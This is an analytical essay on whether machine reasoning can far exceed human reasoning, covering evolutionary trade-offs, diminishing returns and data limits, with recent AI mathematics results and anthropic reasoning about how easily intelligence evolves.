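Perhaps a brain that was better at arithmetic would have been worse at something that mattered more. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, note that greater intelligence often requires more energy or a longer childhood. It is also less useful where most animals die young, since they have little time to use what they learn.

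Some of these drawbacks no longer matter. A brain that used a fifth more energy would need an extra 4 watts, or about 80 kilocalories a day, roughly what a small banana contains. That could be serious in a famine but is trivial in a rich country. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg proposed in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009) that anyone who claims to improve on an evolved design should explain why evolution hasn't already made the improvement. They accept three answers: conditions have changed, people value something other than reproduction, or evolution couldn't have produced the improvement. The second answer alone is probably enough to explain why evolution didn't make people better at proving theorems.

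The objection therefore explains why selection might have stopped improving human reasoning, but it doesn't show that better reasoning is impossible. It applies more strongly to a system that has to do everything a brain does with the same energy and size. In such a system, more tissue for reasoning would leave less for other abilities, so a better reasoner might notice danger later or fall over more often.

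Goldfeder and colleagues think machines face a similar trade-off, and cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats any other on average over all possible problems. If every continuation of a string of zeros and ones is equally likely, every method of predicting the next digit is right half the time. But the real world has regularities, and a method that exploits them can be better at nearly every task people care about. Finite capacity is a more practical constraint, though specialized models haven't always done better because of it. GPT-6 Astra, a general model, beat the best specialized robot model in Nvidia's simulated test.

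### Diminishing returns

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on work with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan names three limits on human abilities. In chess people can't compute enough, in medical research nobody has enough knowledge, and in writing the limit is intrinsic to the task. Faster or better thinking removes only the limit on computing, and he holds that most tasks aren't like chess.

Chance sets a limit of this kind on forecasting. Suppose an event has a true probability *p*, a forecaster gives it probability *q*, and the penalty is the squared error. The average penalty is

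*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

If an event's probability *p* is 0.7 and the forecaster says 0.6, the expected squared-error penalty is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. Perfect reasoning would remove only the 0.01. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people in many fields are already about this close to the limit.

But *p* depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who found a clue that made the event 95 per cent likely would face a minimum penalty of less than 0.05, and a better reasoner might find clues that others miss. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that people can't tell from their own position how random the world is. One of its examples is protein structure prediction, where accuracy had levelled off at about 40 per cent before DeepMind's program AlphaFold reached about 90. The earlier figure comes from programs that people had designed, so it doesn't measure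 unaided human reasoning. AlphaFold also learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so its success depended heavily on data.

Thorstad (2022) argues for diminishing returns on different grounds in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing has brought at best linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. This is a serious problem for Moravec's assumption that a millionfold gain in speed would be enough. Weather forecasts did keep improving, however, so not all of earlier forecasters' errors were due to chance.

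Whether returns diminish also depends on the scale. Braun's small chess network gained almost 1,600 rating points from 100,000 times as much search, or about 96 points per doubling. On the Elo scale, 400 points multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so each doubling multiplied the odds by

10^(96/400) ≈ 1.7.

Each doubling of computing added the same amount to the rating, while the odds grew almost as fast as the computing. General reasoning has no agreed scale, so it is hard to say how quickly its returns diminish. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats these returns as the key issue and proposes writing them as explicit curves.

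Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find because people find the easy ones first. For every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad thinks the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so artificial researchers would face it too.

These points count mainly against the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. They suggest that progress will slow above the human level, but not that it will stop close to that level.

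### When data and experiments are the limit

If better thinking speeds up only part of a project, the rest soon sets the pace. When thinking takes a fraction *f* of the time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. Suppose a ten-year drug project consists of two years of thinking and eight of experiments and trials. Instant thinking would shorten it only to eight years.

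A better reasoner might also choose experiments well enough to need fewer of them. If it needed only half as many, the same project would take four years. The quality of reasoning could therefore matter much more than its speed, but even an excellent reasoner has to wait to see whether a drug harms patients after five years.

In a separate article, Forethought considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. Its author looked hard for such data bottlenecks and came to doubt that they would stop AI progress from accelerating. People learn jobs from far fewer examples, so the need for millions comes from current algorithms rather than the jobs themselves. That is a good reason to expect machines to reach human performance with less data, but it doesn't show how far they could surpass it.

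### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

Research mathematics is much closer to general reasoning than chess is, because a mathematician has to decide which ideas might bear on a problem and often has to invent new ones. Claude, which helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, also writes software and answers questions about law, so it isn't specialized in mathematics the way Stockfish is in chess.

The results are strong evidence that people were nowhere near the limit in this field. They also weaken the comparison with fishing, since by Thorstad's reasoning only the hard problems were left. Yet a different kind of solver succeeded on 32 much-discussed problems within six months, including many that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

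The results are much weaker evidence about medicine, law or AI research, where answers are slower and harder to check. They also don't show whether a better reasoner could run on as little energy as the brain. One solution took 350 to 3,500 kilowatt-hours, based on the earlier rough estimate of 500 to 5,000 hours of H100 time per success and 700 watts per processor. A brain uses that much in 2 to 20 years. The true figures may be lower. Several mathematicians who had each thought about the same problem for decades could also have used more energy than the machine without solving it.

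Narayanan and Kapoor would count some of this as human achievement, since they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this definition credits every improvement in AI to the human partner. In chess, human partners stopped improving the engine's play around 2013. Mathematics hasn't clearly reached that point, because Alpöge supplied the initial strategy for the Riemann proof.

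### What evolution's success shows about difficulty

An argument related to Moravec's starts from how quickly reasoning evolved. If blind selection produced it in 100,000 years, it can't be very difficult, and engineers should be able to match and then surpass it. In 1976 Moravec drew a similar lesson from evolution in general, comparing intelligent animals to the birds, bats and insects that showed flight was possible before people managed it.

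Shulman and Bostrom point out that human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, everyone who asks how often it evolves lives on a planet where it did. This is called an observation selection effect.

Reasoning evolved quickly on Earth, but it could still have been extremely improbable. In an example from Hanson that Shulman and Bostrom quote, people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Nearly everyone fails. In the rare successes, the three hardest locks each take roughly 0.2 to 0.3 hours, and a lock that normally took a million years would take about as long.

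How much this matters depends on an unsettled question about probability. Imagine that God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of all the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1 per cent are if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you also favour hypotheses on which more people exist. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, which cancels the first effect and leaves the probability of heads at 1/2.

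Under the self-sampling assumption, we can't infer from our existence whether intelligence evolves easily, because all evolved observers find that it evolved. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence overwhelmingly favours easy evolution, since that would produce vastly more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to settling a biological question with almost no biological evidence.

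Anyone who prefers self-sampling can still learn from abilities that evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses remember, communicate by sight and use tools. Human observers could have existed without clever octopuses, so octopus-level intelligence probably evolves fairly easily from such an ancestor. Slides by Shulman list three remaining possibilities for human-level intelligence: it may also evolve easily, it may be a hard step from the level of a crow or chimpanzee, or the shared ancestor may have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend.

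Timing also limits how much luck recent human evolution could have involved. Suppose there were five very improbable steps and human intelligence was the last. In the model behind the lock example, the other four would occur at random times over the preceding 4 billion years. The chance that any of them occurred in the last 6 million years, since the human and chimpanzee lineages split, is about 0.6 per cent. Human reasoning may therefore have needed one very improbable step in that period, but probably not several.

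The selection effect doesn't apply to chess engines or computer-checked proofs, because people would be here to ask the question whether or not machines had succeeded. These results remain good evidence of how far machines can surpass human performance. But the models that did research mathematics learned from human writing, so they benefited from any luck evolution had in producing human intelligence. Their success doesn't show that engineers could have reached human-level reasoning without human examples.
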